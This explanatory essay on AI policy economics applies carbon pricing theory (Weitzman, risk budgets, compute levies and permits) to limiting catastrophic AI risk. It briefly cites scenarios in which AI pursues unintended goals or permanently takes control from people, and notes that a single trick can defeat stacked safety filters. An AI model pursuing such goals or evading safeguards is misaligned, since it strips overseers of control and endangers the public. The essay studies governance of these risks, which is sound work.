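A government can fix the price of emissions and let the quantity vary, as with a tax, or fix the quantity and let the price vary, as with a cap. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the two are equivalent when the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. When the cost of cutting emissions is uncertain, neither gives the ideal result, and the better choice depends on how steeply the marginal cost and marginal benefit curves slope.

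If both curves are straight lines and the uncertainty only shifts the cost curve up or down, then

Average advantage of a fixed price = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here c is the slope of the marginal abatement cost curve, b is how fast marginal damage rises with emissions, and σ² is the average squared error in the cost estimate. A fixed price is better than a fixed quantity if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

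In the first section's example, marginal abatement cost rises by £2 for each million tonnes cut, damage is £60 a tonne, and the best cut is 30 million tonnes. Suppose every cut turns out to cost either £20 a tonne more or £20 less than officials expected, with even odds. Under a £60 tax, firms cut 20 million tonnes if costs are high and 40 million if they are low. Under a cap, they cut 30 million either way. The table gives the average loss compared with what a fully informed government would have chosen.

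| Damage from one more tonne | Loss with a £60 tax | Loss with a fixed cut of 30 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| £60 at every level of emissions | none | £100 million |
| Rises by £2 with each million tonnes emitted | £50 million | £50 million |
| Rises by £6 with each million tonnes emitted | £225 million | £25 million |

The formula doesn't include uncertainty about damage. If the regulator's errors about damage are unrelated to its errors about cost, they do equal harm under a tax and a cap. In this analysis, the wide range of SCC estimates is therefore not a reason to prefer a cap.

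Under the formula, a price works better than a fixed quantity for one year's CO2 emissions. An extra billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.00045 degrees. If damage grows with the square of warming, this raises the damage from the next tonne by roughly 0.02% at 2 degrees of warming. In the worked example, cutting an extra billion tonnes in a year raises the marginal cost by $10. A fixed quantity is better suited to pollution that becomes dangerous above some daily level, such as smog.

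The total emitted over a century matters more. In the damage curves compared earlier, an extra tonne does twice as much harm at 4 degrees as at 2 if the exponent is 2, and four times as much if it is 3. A government that set one price for the whole century and misjudged the cost of cutting emissions could miss its emissions target by a very large amount. But the losses Weitzman describes last only until the regulator revises the price. A sensible compromise is to fix the price for a few years at a time and adjust it to keep cumulative emissions on course. Governments can get a similar result from a cap by letting firms save permits for expensive years, and *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* supports this for pollutants that accumulate.

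A sharp threshold gives the strongest reason to fix a quantity. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplane flights. Offering a price per flight might attract the cheapest planes, but too few flights would be disastrous, so it is better to order the right number even if that wastes money.

The argument for a fixed limit is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose a disaster would cost $50 trillion, and its trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 1,000 billion tonnes. Every tonne in that range then adds $50 of expected harm, so expected marginal damage is flat and a price is preferable under the formula. A planner could still stop at the start of the range, as the safe minimum standard requires, but would have to justify that by minimax reasoning or some other aversion to the worst case.

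### Revising the limit

Dietz and Fankhauser propose that governments set a target from broad evidence, derive the price from abatement costs, and revise both as they learn more. To set the target, officials would consult many models of costs and benefits and use their own judgement about what the models leave out. Dietz and Fankhauser compare this with the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which consults a suite of models but makes its own decision on interest rates.

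The comparison fits the price better than the target, because errors about abatement cost become apparent much sooner than errors about damage. This suggests revising the price often, perhaps every five years, as Britain promised to do with its carbon values, and revising the target much less often.

The main worry about revision is that a limit governments can change doesn't bind them. Investors seem to have had this worry in 2009. Dietz and Fankhauser found that prices for later delivery of European emission permits rose by about 5% a year up to December 2012, but by almost 8% a year over the following two years, when new market rules would apply. They thought investors would want more than 10% to bet on the price in 2020. A permit expected to cost €30 in 2020 would be worth about €17.50 in 2009 to investors who want a return of 5% a year, but only about €10.50 to those who want 10%. Doubts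 about future policy can therefore weaken the incentive to invest in clean technology long before any government changes a rule.

A permanent limit would not remove those doubts, because any parliament can repeal a law. But governments can say in advance which new facts justify a revision. If scientists revise their estimate of warming per tonne, officials could recalculate the carbon budget automatically. Changing the temperature limit or the accepted probability would need a public vote, because those are value judgements. Rising costs alone would not loosen the limit unless they passed a level that the legislature had already called unacceptable, much like Bishop's clause for species.

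A stricter rule would let governments tighten the limit but never loosen it. In the three-climate example, the world would keep to the 1,000-billion budget even if the climate proved mild, which adds almost $6 trillion to the average cost. Credibility may be worth that cost, but governments that can never loosen a limit have a reason to start with a weak one.

Cost-risk analysis offers another kind of revision rule. The penalty stays fixed while the budget and price change as scientists learn more, but the method can reward delay. *Evaluating Delayed Climate Policy by Cost-Risk Analysis* (Roth, Neubersch and Held, 2020) applied it to late action. According to Held, delay lowered the cost of cutting emissions, whereas it raises that cost under a fixed limit, and delay until 2050 could multiply the climate risk by three or four. The planner spends less because the penalty was set before the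 delay and was never high enough to make the world catch up. A legislature that adopted such a penalty would have to raise it after avoidable delays, or later governments could lower their own costs by waiting.

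## What a risk budget for AI would mean

A two-degree limit is in practice a limit on the probability of exceeding two degrees, and governments could also limit the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. A risk budget caps the total risk from all the activities of a stated set of actors over a stated period. For example, governments might agree to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years below 1%, however many companies build AI. No government appears to have done so, and existing laws and company policies use narrower limits.

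| Limit | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computing power used to train one model | Extra legal duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as in the EU's AI Act |
| Capability threshold | What one model can do | Extra safeguards for a model that can attack well-defended networks by itself |
| Risk threshold | Estimated likelihood and severity of harm from one system or activity | No release if it raises the yearly chance of a certain attack by more than 0.1 percentage points |
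| Risk budget | Estimated risk from all systems and developers together | No more than a 1% chance of catastrophe in ten years |

Some writers use "risk budget" for a single system. *CENTRY* (2026) divides one AI system's allowable risk among its data, hardware and models. Under the definitions above, the system's total allowable risk is a risk threshold, because it leaves out the risk from everyone else's systems.

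### Why separate limits do not cap the total

Suppose ten developers each run a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year for ten years. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one is about 9.5%, even though each developer stayed within a limit that sounds strict. Keeping the total to 1% would require each developer to hold its risk to about 0.01% a year.

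| Number of developers | Ten-year total if each runs 0.1% a year | Yearly limit for each if the total is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 | 26% | 1 in 30,000 |

If the 0.1% applied to each new model, and each of the ten developers released four models a year, the total would reach 33%.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledging that their own precautions can't control the overall risk unless other developers take similar ones. OpenAI takes other developers into account by assessing "marginal risk", the risk that its model adds to what would exist anyway.

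Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one company, but it can miss risk that several companies create together. Suppose a new kind of model would raise the yearly chance of a terrorist attack by one percentage point, and a second model of the same kind would add almost nothing. Two companies are about to release such models. Each can argue that its own model adds almost nothing because the other company will go ahead anyway. Both therefore stay under a threshold of 0.1 points, and the risk rises by a full point. Under a risk budget, regulators would count that point once and need a rule for dividing it between the companies.

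### The arguments over risk thresholds

A risk budget needs the same kind of estimate as a risk threshold for a single system, so it has the same problems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against using such thresholds for the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

A risk threshold applies to the harm itself, not a proxy for it such as a test score. Companies can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, which stops them from spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. If they set the threshold in advance, they can't train an expensive model and then decide that whatever risk it carries is acceptable. They also have to act on their risk estimates. Regulators can let companies find the best safeguards instead of writing detailed rules that soon go out of date.

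One objection to a risk budget for AI is that nobody can estimate the risks well. There have been few accidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. AI has so many uses that a company can't foresee every consequence or be responsible for all of them. People disagree about how much to value future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

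The disagreement over values is the weakest of these objections, since a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it wrote down a number. The incentive to produce low estimates is more serious. It undermines the benefit of setting the threshold in advance, because a company that can't change the threshold can still lower its estimate, and outsiders will struggle to prove the estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors.

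They conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, because computing power is easy to measure but a poor predictor of danger. They also think regulators have more right than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

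### Numbers from other industries

US aviation regulators allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. They derived this limit from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so regulators wanted such failures to cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 possible failures could destroy an aircraft, and divided that allowance equally among them.

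According to MathPages, a technical website, a failure at exactly this limit has a 1% chance of happening in 10 million flight hours. With 100 such possible failures, the chance that at least one happens in that time is 63%. Because the limit applies per hour, the total grows with traffic. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, it would allow five accidents a year from system failures, and at 100 million hours it would allow ten. That is tolerable for air travel because the benefits grow with the number of flights and the world survives each crash, but it would not be tolerable for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

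Regulators also do without probabilities in some cases. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers, exempts some evacuation equipment from the numerical test because evacuations happen in too many different ways to calculate the odds. The agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Koessler and colleagues prefer capability thresholds for a similar reason.

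In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. In several industries, operators must keep reducing risks that fall between two such limits until the cost of a further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Like Bishop's exception for unacceptably large costs, this rule lets cost decide some cases, but cost cannot justify a risk above the upper limit.

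US regulators once set a separate limit for rocket launches of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and the force of a blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, but a launch company with little toxic fuel could now accept more risk from debris.

There is much less agreement about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They found that regulators mostly copied the thresholds of other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs and benefits.

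These figures give little guidance on how large a budget for AI should be. If a one-in-a-million chance per year of 1,000 deaths is acceptable, keeping expected deaths the same gives a limit for human extinction of about one in 8 trillion a year. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* similarly extends the limits used for radiation safety, and asks whether to count people who would never be born. If humanity could survive for another billion years, counting them would make the limit about ten million times stricter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the trade-off between extinction risk and AI's benefits, finds in one scenario that people should accept a one-off risk of up to 0.28%, billions of times more than one in 8 trillion. A government could use evidence to reject some budgets, but the choice between these would depend mostly on how it valued AI's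 benefits and future people.

### What exists for AI in late 2026

Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk by its severity. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the AI Act, SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call for assessments of severe risk but leave the methods largely undefined.

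| Source | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | No number |
| EU code of practice | Each developer decides | Number or words, as the developer chooses |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | No number |
| Google DeepMind, for cyberattacks | "Severe scale" | No number |
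| Meta | Outcomes described in words, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | No number |

The company rows draw on Anterola and colleagues and on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which found that no developer stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had postponed choosing a threshold for cyberattacks, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy, though it continued to test its models' cyberattack abilities.

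The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a system of risk thresholds. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but an estimate can be a phrase such as "unlikely". They also define tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and add a safety margin. They can proceed only if they judge each risk, and the model's overall risk, to be acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose the acceptable level themselves but must do so in advance. Developers assess overall risk one model at a time, so ten of them could all comply without anyone adding up their risks. The European Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules for these models was due to begin in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's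 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that regulators set the tolerable risk as a probability and severity per unit of time. Developers would then translate it into pairs of measurable thresholds, so that a model that reaches a certain score on a dangerous task needs a certain level of protection. Its example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If ten developers each ran a 10% risk independently, the chance of at least one such event would be about 65% a year.

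### Does risk add up like carbon?

AI risk only partly meets the five conditions that make a carbon budget usable: a running total, equal units, measurement, conversion into harm, and divisible shares.

Measurement is the weakest point. If ten developers went ten years without a catastrophe, their record would still be consistent with a yearly risk of about 3% per developer, 300 times the limit of one in 10,000. Nuclear operators have about 20,000 reactor-years of experience, enough to roughly check a figure of one in 10,000.

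Estimates therefore depend on experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI over five years. They estimated that even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the chance of a catastrophic outcome would be above 10% for five of the risks and above 5% for all 24. Their answers were within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, but if an estimate is ten times too low, a risk that appears to meet a 1% budget is actually 10%.

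The disagreement is wider for the worst outcomes. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord says that some people put the chance that humanity would never recover from a collapse of civilisation at 0.1%, while others put it at 90%. Two analysts who agreed on the chance of a collapse could therefore differ by a factor of 900 on the chance of a permanent one.

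Adding risks requires knowing how they are related. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 78% if the 24 risks in the expert survey were independent, but could be little more than 10% if they all happened in the same circumstances. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a "total risk" figure as the ideal for decision-makers, but warns that modelling a limited set of scenarios probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause most of the harm.

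Correlation between developers' risks can lower the total risk. Suppose all ten rely on the same safety technique, which has a one-in-ten chance of being worthless. If it is, each runs a 1% risk every year, and if it works, they run none. Each developer's average risk is still 0.1% a year at the start, but the ten-year total is 6.3% instead of 9.5%.

Correlation within one developer's safeguards does the opposite. If a dangerous request has to get past two filters that each fail once in 100 attempts, the developer might estimate that both fail together once in 10,000. If one trick defeats both filters, the true rate could be one in 100. A developer whose share of the budget was one in 10,000 would then exceed it a hundredfold while believing it had stayed within it.

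Whether a risk budget has **equal units** depends on what it covers. A 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 50 people is not interchangeable with a 0.1% chance of human extinction. One solution is to count expected harm, such as expected deaths, but then enough small accidents would use up as much of the budget as a catastrophe. Another is to set a separate budget for each kind of disaster. This would give developers less freedom to trade one risk against another, but nobody would have to decide how harmful a power cut is compared with an epidemic.

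**Conversion** links risk to something a regulator can observe. One number is enough for carbon, but researchers need a separate model for each way AI could cause harm. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, compare the result with and without AI, and adjust it for how widely the developer releases the model. They describe their inputs as illustrative. Even the baseline, the damage cybercrime does without AI, is uncertain, at about $500 billion a year with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support any number. Such conversions also go out of date whenever attackers or defenders learn something new.

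Computing power would be much easier to count, but a budget measured in training operations would treat a harmless model and a dangerous one alike if both took the same number of operations to train.

Dividing a risk budget among AI developers is possible in principle but difficult in practice. Equal shares would shrink each time a new company entered, while shares based on present activity would reward the developers that already take the most risk. Regulators would also struggle to decide whose share a harm should count against. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Regulators would have to either count everything that strangers might do with the model against the developer's share or try to find those strangers and hold them responsible.

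Countries face the same difficulty. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute interview about his book of the same name, Ord says that if one country holds back, others may run ahead and create a similar amount of risk. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, and he would rather build institutions that help countries make such decisions together than try to slow technology down. A risk budget would need such institutions as well as better estimates.

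### A budget for the whole future

Ord applies the idea to all of humanity's future. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a collapse from which people never recover. Even a small risk, if it never falls, adds up over time to near certainty. *what is existential security*, a commentary on his book, quotes his conclusion that humanity needs "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and should treat the risk it can run as a "non-renewable resource".

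At a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the risks would add up to about 10%, leaving humanity a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. The commentary points out that the risk does not have to keep falling if it is low enough and the future is finite. For example, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

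Ord puts the existential risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century, so AI could use up a risk budget of 10% by itself. His estimate for nuclear war is one in 1,000. AI might also reduce other risks. If it halved the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at one in 30, it would lower the total by about 1.7 percentage points. Regulators who gave developers credit for such reductions would face the same problem as climate planners who count on future carbon removal, because they would be accepting risk now in exchange for reductions that might never happen.

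CO2 stays in the atmosphere, but a 5% risk of extinction that people run and survive has no effect on their descendants. Those descendants could set a new budget of 10%, and people in every later century could do the same. If people used the full 10% each century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be only 35%.

A record of how much of the risk budget had been used would give later generations little reason to stop taking risks, since the risks their ancestors survived do not affect what is best for them. They would have reason to keep risk low because of the value of the future still ahead. Ord's argument therefore supports keeping risk low in every period better than it supports tracking total risk across centuries.

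A budget is more useful for developers who run risks at the same time, because their risks add up regardless of what happened the year before. The closest climate equivalent is a cap on yearly methane emissions. For AI, that would mean a limit on the combined risk from all developers in any one year, for instance 0.1%. Developers could not save unused risk for later years. Ten years at that limit would add up to a risk of about 1%.

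## Pricing AI development to meet a risk budget

A government could price AI risk in either of the ways it prices carbon. It could estimate the harm done by a little more risk and charge developers that amount, or it could set a risk budget and charge whatever keeps developers within it. Economists have estimated the harm, but the prices that would meet a budget are still mostly hypothetical.

### What a 1% risk is worth

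US agencies usually value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the person who faces it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this to the chance that AI kills everyone. If that chance is 1%, removing it is worth more to each American than a year's output per person, about $85,000. Jones spreads the $100,000 over 20 years, which gives $5,000 a year, and arrives at spending of about 5% of GDP a year. The calculation leaves out any benefit to future generations. Jones compares the result with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

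The $100,000 is the most that removing the whole risk could be worth. The right amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, so Jones built a model to estimate it.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
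| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations that Jones ran with values drawn at random from the ranges, the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

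Spending the baseline 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person but remove only a third of the risk, a reduction worth about $33,000. Even removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000. The model seems to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the best spending in the baseline is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At an initial risk of 5%, one of the median answers in a large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best spending would be about 8% of GDP a year. Heavy spending can therefore still be justified, but only at a higher risk than Jones assumed. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably too high as well.

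Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should spend much more on reducing the risk, but doubts that governments value avoiding extinction as highly as the sum of all the individual lives. She tests this using asteroid defence. By her rough estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to halve a risk of 2.4 in 100,000 over ten years, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones would use. This is evidence of what governments will pay, which may differ from what they should pay. Chevalier suggests that voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge.

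She also points out that a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else for free. Most countries spend almost nothing on asteroid defense. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country that sees others slow down may speed up to win the business they gave up.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari questions what the spending would buy. Most proposals for reducing the risk also change how fast companies develop AI, so safety spending is hard to treat as a separate purchase. He adds that surveys of AI researchers may be biased, and that society will learn more about the danger over time, whereas Jones models a single decision at the start. The first point matters most for setting a price, because nobody can say how much risk a given charge would remove without knowing what it costs to reduce the risk.

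Jones's method gives something like a social cost of carbon for AI risk. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction costs 340 million Americans $3.4 billion. If all 8 billion people count equally, it costs $80 billion.

### Three developers and a budget

Suppose three developers each create 10 units of risk, where a unit is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The marginal cost of cutting risk rises by $1 billion with each unit cut for developer A, $2 billion for B and $3 billion for C. The government sets a risk budget of 19 units, so the developers together have to cut 11 of their 30.

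At a charge of $6 billion a unit, each developer cuts until cutting another unit would cost more than the charge. A cuts 6 units, B cuts 3 and C cuts 2, for a total of 11. Any lower charge would produce too few cuts to meet the budget.

| Developer | Units cut at $6 billion a unit | Cost | Cost if each cuts the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $18 billion | $6.7 billion |
| B | 3 | $9 billion | $13.4 billion |
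| C | 2 | $6 billion | $20.2 billion |
| Total | 11 | $33 billion | $40.3 billion |

The uniform price saves about $7 billion compared with equal cuts, for the reason Baumol and Oates gave about factories and sulphur. But developers also pay $114 billion in charges on the 19 units they still create, more than three times what they spend on safety. The government could avoid these charges by giving each developer permits for 6⅓ units. A would then sell permits for 2⅓ units to the other two for $14 billion and recover most of its costs.

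Under a damage-based charge, the same developers would cut about 6 units at $3.4 billion a unit and all 30 at $80 billion. The budget of 19 falls between these results only because somebody chose it.

### The missing numbers

No regulator can run this scheme yet, because nobody can reliably measure a unit of AI risk or knows what it costs to remove one.

An AI regulator would have to rely on estimates to set the price. It can't find the price by trial and error, as Baumol and Oates's river authority could, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the risk was 19 units or 1,900.

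*How to pace the US frontier*, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, proposes that outside assessors with the same access as an employee estimate the existential risk from each company's work over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

That limit comes from an illustration in which full-speed development, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from people. The researchers guess that regulation could lower that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. This works out at roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. The 40% is the lowest risk they think one country could reach alone, not a level they call acceptable. A national carbon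 target similarly reflects what other countries will accept.

They expect companies to press assessors for low estimates, and warn that a government could use these subjective judgements to punish a company it dislikes. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse because it can apply to every company equally.

The cost of cutting risk is even less well known. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan therefore uses the AI Futures Project's guesses to work out what a monthly risk ceiling of about 5% for all companies combined would require. The danger from the final model would have to fall by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17 months.

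The position of this abatement curve, which is measured in time, depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a foreign rival catches up if development takes more than 30 months. If safety research is as productive as guessed, the cheapest plan of its kind costs customers 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. If a regulator has to allow for research being about 30% less productive, the plan that still works costs 13%. At half the assumed productivity, no plan can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

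Slowing AI development can even increase the risk of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development means more months spent running dangerous models. In that case, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A regulator who assumed that every slowdown reduces risk could set a price that increases it.

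### Charging for computing power

Proposals often avoid these problems by charging for computing power, or compute, which data centres already meter and bill. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax could lower risk even if companies bought just as many chips. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that a tax can address a harm indirectly by raising public money, without making anyone pay the full social cost of their actions.

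Joel Christoph's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits instead. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them over a given period, and let developers trade permits within the cap. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.5, a run that uses 100 units of compute would need 50 permits, and with a multiplier of 2 it would need 200. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme, and auction revenue would pay for audits and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

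Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". He expects trouble with defining high-stakes runs, with developers who split their work to stay below the threshold, and with monitoring that turns into surveillance. He still thinks an imperfect price is better than none.

The multiplier is the scheme's weak point. If evaluators set it correctly, compute permits become risk permits and the cap becomes a risk budget. If they can't distinguish a multiplier of 0.5 from one of 2, a developer may pay four times what it should, or a quarter. The scheme therefore needs the same risk estimates that charging for compute was supposed to avoid. It would be easy to run without multipliers, but a developer would then pay as much for compute used for safety research as for compute used on a more dangerous model.

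*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) agrees with Koessler and colleagues that compute alone is at most a first filter for risk, partly because it doesn't account for how companies distribute their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that much of a system's ability now comes from the software built around a model and the compute used to run it, so rules based on training compute may miss the danger.

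*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute limits as pragmatic because tests can't reveal every risk, but accepts that better algorithms make any fixed limit obsolete. If algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a fixed cap would after five years allow models that once needed 32 times the cap. The cap would have to halve every year to stay equally strict, and the charge per unit of compute would have to rise to match.

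Compute can also be priced for other reasons. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a yearly cap on the compute used to serve consumers, to encourage efficient models, and exempts training. Such a market could work as intended without making the most dangerous training run more expensive.

### When dearer compute makes developers safer

A levy on compute makes both dangerous work and safety work more expensive, so its effect on risk isn't obvious. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies this effect with a model of a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, but it can also make a system harder to keep safe, and a disaster caused by any developer hurts them all.

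Three numbers decide the outcome. α is how quickly safety improves with the compute spent on it, β is how quickly performance improves with compute, and θ is how strongly better performance undermines safety. When the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α ÷ β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and a levy leads every developer to buy a quarter as much compute for each purpose. Performance halves, and so does the direct contribution of safety research. If θ is 2, the weaker systems are four times easier to keep safe, so the odds of avoiding a disaster double. If θ is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times easier to keep safe, so the odds fall by about 30%.

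Jensen and colleagues checked this rule numerically in many cases but did not prove it. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced AI, so a finance ministry cannot use the model to determine whether a levy would help. It can still check whether each generation of AI models needs a growing share of compute to keep it safe, which would make a levy more likely to reduce risk.

A levy in one country raises costs for only some competitors, and the model gives mixed results when prices differ. A developer with a huge cost advantage can be careful and still win. A small advantage can be less safe than none, because rivals cut corners to catch up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the model's creators, concludes that changing compute prices alone is not especially promising. Discounts for developers who pass a safety audit are probably much better. Such an audit is easier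 than a full risk estimate, because the auditor only has to decide whether a developer has met a standard.

The price needed also depends on the prize for winning. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), three competing companies get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Each company races partly because it bears only some of the danger it creates, and partly because arriving first wins customers. Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk to the competition for customers, averaging over two ways of separating the causes. The share is 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

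A levy that charged each company for the danger it imposes on its two competitors would not end the contest between them, so meeting a risk budget would require a higher charge. These figures also rest on the AI Futures Project's guesses, and they leave out harm to the public, which a full damage-based charge would include.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, a company bound by such an accord gains as much from speeding up as it would without one, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 54% even if every company had to use a quarter of its compute for safety.

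### A stopping point instead of a price

Regulators who can't estimate a price could apply the safe minimum standard used in conservation. Developers would not take AI past a stated point unless the cost of holding back was unacceptably large. Auditors would have to be able to recognise that point, but regulators would not need a unit of risk or an abatement curve.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, comes close to pricing AI development to meet a risk budget. It proposes that the government say in advance how far companies can automate AI research before severe risks become likely, and give companies that exceed this threshold incentives to reallocate resources. This is looser than a safe minimum standard, because a company could continue past the threshold if it accepted the incentives' cost.

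Ciriacy-Wantrup would have set the stopping point at the cautious end of the uncertain range. That could matter for AI because, in Gan's scenario, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and 3 months to cover the rest, and those last 3 months carry three quarters of the danger. A regulator who waited for clear signs of trouble might have only weeks to act. The dangerous stage in that scenario starts when AI fully automates coding, which would be an earlier and more visible place to stop.

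The exception for unacceptable cost is harder to transfer to AI. Each competing government could always claim that holding back would let a rival overtake it. The US committee that exempted Gulf drilling from the Endangered Species Act in March 2026 relied on a national security finding and never weighed the value of the oil against the risk to the whale. An AI standard with a similar exception might last only until the first serious race. Legislators could guard against this by requiring evidence of the rival's progress and a public comparison of the risks on both sides.

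### A budget of zero

Banning a kind of AI sets its risk budget at zero. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* in the magazine Reason (2026), the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development.

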